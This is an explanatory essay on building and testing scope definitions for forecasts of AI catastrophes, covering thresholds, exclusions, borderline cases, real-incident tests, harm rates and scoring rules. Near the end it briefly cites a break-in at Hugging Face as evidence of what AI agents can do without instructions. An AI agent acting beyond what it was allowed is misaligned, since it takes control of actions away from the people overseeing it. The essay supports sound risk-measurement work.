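Forecasters can't stop newspapers from shortening their definitions, but they can publish a full scope definition for readers to look up, and test it beforehand on cases likely to cause arguments. The work is easiest in this order:

1. State the decision that the forecast will inform.
2. Fill in the severity threshold, unit of counting, causal test, pathways, and time and place.
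3. List the exclusions, with the reason for each and the direction in which it biases the result.
4. Add a residual category for pathways that nobody has listed.
5. Name the people who will judge whether an event counts, and the sources they will use.
6. Try the definition on past and invented cases, and repair it.
7. Publish it with the forecast.
8. Number each version and record what changed.

Writing a scope definition starts with identifying the decision it will inform, because that decision settles many of the later choices. Without it, the threshold is largely a matter of taste. *CruxBench* (2026), which studies forecasting questions, found that even pairs of questions with very similar meanings shared a numerical threshold only 16% of the time.

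### A sample definition

A country's emergency-planning office might divide its budget among floods, epidemics and industrial accidents using the chance that each will kill at least 50 people in the country in a single event within five years. To get a comparable figure for AI, the office would use the same threshold, time window and place. Its definition might look like this.

| Part | Rule in version 1.0 |
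|---|---|
| Severity threshold | At least 50 deaths. Forecasters also give probabilities for at least 500 and at least 5,000. |
| Unit of counting | Deaths belong to one incident if they come from the same fault or the same attackers and fall within twelve months. |
| Causal test | A death counts only if it would probably not have happened had no AI system, from any company, been available for the task. |
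| Pathways | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; failures of infrastructure, transport or medical systems; anything else that meets the other rules. |
| Time and place | The first death falls between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. The deaths occur in the country, but the AI system and its users can be anywhere. |
| Judges | An epidemiologist, a software engineer and a retired judge, none of whom made a forecast. They vote separately before conferring, and the majority decides. |
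| Sources | Official investigations, then coroners' records and developers' logs. News reports alone are not enough. |
| Answer | "Yes", "no" or "not enough evidence", by 30 June 2033. |

The office lists its exclusions separately.

| Exclusion | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in war | The defence ministry assesses them, and much of the evidence is secret | Lowers the probability, perhaps by a lot |
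| Suicides of chatbot users | Judges can rarely tell which deaths a chatbot caused | Lowers the probability |
| Injuries and financial losses | The office's other forecasts count only deaths | Lowers the probability, especially for cyberattacks |
| Slow loss of human influence | Nobody can agree on when it has happened | Leaves out a possible catastrophe altogether |
| Lives that AI saves | They are hard to estimate | Makes AI look more dangerous overall |

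Leaving out benefits doesn't change the probability of the target event, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know whether AI makes the country safer.

Naming the sources in advance probably prevents some disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 prediction markets, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.08% for markets that used an automated price feed, 0.66% for those that relied on the question's description alone and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. Part of the difference must come from the subject matter, since questions about prices are easier to settle than most. A price feed can't settle whether an AI catastrophe has occurred, so the office has to choose its judges and documents with more care.

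Dates can also make a question impossible to resolve. Of the unresolvable questions in *CruxBench*, 18% failed because an event or a data release fell outside the question's time window, and half failed because the data were missing, unstable or not detailed enough. The sample definition gives its judges 18 months after the window closes to decide, because the last deaths could come a year after the first and investigations take time.

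### Borderline cases

Traders who follow the news closely can still lose money when a question's definition is unclear. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders broadly agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet didn't count, and the price fell almost to zero. The market then resolved as "yes". If the question's writer had tested the definition against a hypothetical rescue mission beforehand, one more sentence could have settled whether it counted.

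The planning office tries seven invented cases.

| Case | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty drug-dosing system kills 90 patients in 70 hospitals over eight months | Yes | One fault, within twelve months |
| Criminals use an AI agent to cause blackouts that kill 38 people here and 26 in the next country | No | Only 38 deaths in the country |
| An AI-assisted attack on hospitals kills 120 people, of whom about 70 would have died in an attack without AI | Yes | AI accounts for 50 deaths |
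| A bomber gets instructions from a chatbot that any library could have supplied, and kills 80 people | No | The deaths would probably have happened anyway |
| Drivers follow an AI-generated evacuation map onto a flooded road, and 52 die | Yes | "Anything else" |
| An engineered virus kills 3,000 people, and nobody can find out whether AI helped to design it | Not enough evidence | The causal test has no answer |
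| A software fault in self-driving lorries kills 70 people in a year, but human drivers would have killed 90 over the same distance | Unclear | The causal test has two readings |

The hospital attack counts only because the rule's threshold is "at least 50". The same 50 deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for catching this kind of problem, which involves checking whether each cutoff is exact, for example "at least 50%" or "more than 50%", and whether a technicality could make the question resolve contrary to its intent.

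The judges need a third answer, "unsure", for cases like the virus. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable, including about cause and severity. If the judges had to answer "no" whenever they were unsure, the record would make AI look safer than it was.

The lorry case reveals a gap in version 1.0. Without AI, the 70 people who died would probably have lived, but total deaths would have been 20 higher. Version 1.1 could apply the test to the people who actually died and have the judges record any lives saved separately. That suits an office preparing for disasters, but a transport ministry deciding whether to allow the lorries would want the net figure.

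### Ten real incidents

Invented cases test only for problems their inventor thought of, so the office should also test the definition on real incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* classifies 1,600 reported incidents by cause, harm and severity. A random sample of these would include many deepfakes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) instead took one case from each of seven areas of risk, and a second from each of the three most common areas, for a pilot study of how well language models classify incidents.

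Gomez and colleagues ran the fullest published test of this kind, checking their ten incidents against eight criteria for international escalation in a fixed order. The early criteria cover whether AI was a cause and whether the law exempts the area concerned. Later ones cover patterns across incidents, severity, spread across borders, permanent damage and near misses. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed.

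The researchers classed five incidents as needing international coordination, two as needing an alert and three as discards. One of the discards was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets. The framework follows existing legal exemptions and adds none of its own, so the researchers discarded the case before considering how many people had died. Another was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Stephen Casper of the Belfer Center later described what may be the same case and said that the people involved had consulted AI models. If so, the result depended on when the researchers ran the test.

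Their central finding is that escalation rules work only if the definitions and data behind them are good enough, because a gap in either can hide serious events. Rules that require confirmed harm can create such a gap. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when it leads to death or injury. The developer can see the theft but may never learn of any later harm, which will happen outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. A forecaster could list such events separately, because they are evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

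Rules that assess one incident at a time also missed harms that build up. At the peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, none of which would rank as severe on its own. The framework escalated this case after grouping the images. Yet the researchers report that it never reached the required severity level in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate seems to have rested partly on their judgement. For harms with no clear beginning or end, they suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and respond when the losses pass a set tolerance.

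An analyst could also copy the way they documented their choices. They considered 27 possible factors, kept nine, merged nine into others and rejected nine, giving a reason for each decision. For instance, they rejected the attacker's intent because investigators rarely know it early on and because the World Health Organization's rules apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Ten cases are too few to cover every kind of AI risk, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have judged them differently. The same team wrote the rules, chose the incidents and decided which results were right. Their test could therefore find gaps in the rules, but it couldn't measure how often the rules work. Sidhu and colleagues still list validating incident definitions as an open problem.

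### Dividing harm by exposure

A definition can work well on single cases and still produce misleading trends, because incident counts grow with the use of AI. Mengesha and colleagues, whose questions name the people at risk, their exposure, the harm and the period, therefore estimate harm and exposure separately:

harm rate = number of harmful events / number of opportunities for harm

The researchers use direct measurements if possible, otherwise indirect data, and expert judgement if they have neither. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers give no estimate.

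| US case | Harm, 2024 to 2025 | Exposure, 2024 to 2025 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 537 to 1,021 reported crashes | 57 to 187 million miles | 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles |
| Chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2.4 to 4 million bad responses | 4 to 12 million conversations | 60% to 33% |

They classed both trends as "mitigating", which means exposure rose while the harm rate fell. Total harm still grew in both cases. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they gave this classification a weight of 91% for the vehicles and 59% for the chatbots.

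The chatbot result is weaker than it looks because nobody counted the harm independently. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses that OpenAI had reported for its own models, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's figures.

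The method could not classify three other cases: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, deepfake investment scams, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Criminals don't report their failed attempts, so there is no good measure of exposure for the first two. This seriously limits the method's use in forecasting catastrophes, since several of the most worrying pathways are deliberate attacks. The method also compares only two periods at a time, so it would miss a sharp rise that reversed before the end of a period.

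### Why scoring gives slow feedback

Forecasters normally learn from their scores, but scores teach them very little about rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

When the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and a forecast of 0% has one of 0.0100, where lower is better. Ruling out the catastrophe therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. A forecast of 0% even scores better than one of 3%, because it is closer to 1%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that people shouldn't use the score to evaluate forecasting systems, since it encourages forecasts of very small or zero probabilities.

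The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. If the catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, 0.1% scores −6.9 and 0% scores minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But in each year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 0% scores a perfect 0 and one who said 1% scores −0.01, so the overconfident forecaster stays ahead until a catastrophe occurs, which is too late for the scores to be useful.

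Earthquake researchers face the same difficulty with far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares a forecast probability of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 3,000 across 10,000 places. Even when the true probability was 1 in 1,000, the Brier score had a 79% chance of failing to separate the two forecasts with confidence, and the logarithmic score had a 70% chance. Someone who makes one forecast a year about AI catastrophes will have far fewer results to score.

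### Scoring smaller events in the meantime

Forecasts of smaller events give faster feedback. A forecaster in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds forecasts of mid-range quantities more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. The planning office could ask for a forecast of the yearly number of AI incidents with at least five deaths, alongside its forecasts for the thresholds of 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths.

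Suppose a forecaster expects two such incidents a year and nine happen in the first two years. If the true rate were two a year, the chance of nine or more would be about 2%, so the forecaster should raise the estimate. The forecast for 5,000 deaths should rise too if small and large incidents have the same causes, the share that grow large stays steady, and the extra incidents aren't just the result of better reporting.

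The share may not stay steady. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest possible loss from one incident is growing. In 2022 a typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, whereas companies now face wrongful death suits. A forecaster who correctly predicted fewer incidents per use could score very well even as the risk of catastrophe rose.

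The pattern could also break suddenly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how a small random change can push a system past a tipping point and cause extreme damage. Small incidents before the tipping point might then reveal little about the damage after it. The analysis doesn't establish that AI systems are near such a point, but it shows that a smooth incident record isn't enough to rule one out.

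Forecasts of small events also have to be precise enough to be proved wrong. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projected monthly AI incidents up to 2030 from the OECD's records. In its worst case, incidents pass 2,500 a month, and in its best case, strong regulation brings them below the 2024 level. These projections could be checked against monthly counts dozens of times by 2030, but the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so almost any result would fit one of them.

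So far, accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But the rule would have done badly on AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

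Those 38 questions covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and AI test scores. Smaller AI disasters have more in common with large ones than those subjects do, so forecasts of smaller disasters might be a better guide, but nobody has yet collected enough of those forecasts to find out.

### Signs of a bad definition

Disagreement among judges is the easiest fault to detect because the office can measure it before publishing anything. Mengesha and colleagues had several people decide separately whether incidents matched two of their questions. The raters' agreement averaged 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed this much even though the questions were carefully written and the events were fairly simple. If the office's three judges disagree on several of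 its test cases, it should rewrite the rule that divided them, since a majority vote would hide the problem.

A definition is also too narrow if a serious near miss changes nothing. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so the sample definition would rightly have excluded it. But it was evidence about what AI agents can do without instructions. If the office neither records such events nor reviews its forecast after them, it will learn only from disasters.

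Another bad sign is a probability that doesn't fall as severity rises, as happened with the Manifold traders. Even nearly equal probabilities for two different severity thresholds can be a warning, because forecasters may be ignoring the thresholds and answering a vaguer question about whether AI is dangerous.

A change of scope between editions is the hardest fault for readers to notice, but some changes are necessary. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now leave most incidents in "other". They also warn that constant revision makes it impossible to compare years. A growing "other" category is a good reason to revise, but the office should announce the change, as the Early Warning Project did when it widened its target event in 2017.

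The office can keep its figures comparable by forecasting once under both versions. Say its forecasters give 6% under version 1.0 and, on the same day, 9% under version 1.1, which counts more transport accidents. A year later they give 8% under version 1.1 for a window of the same length. Someone who saw only the published figures of 6% and 8% would think the risk had risen. The 9% figure shows that the forecasters now think the risk is slightly lower.
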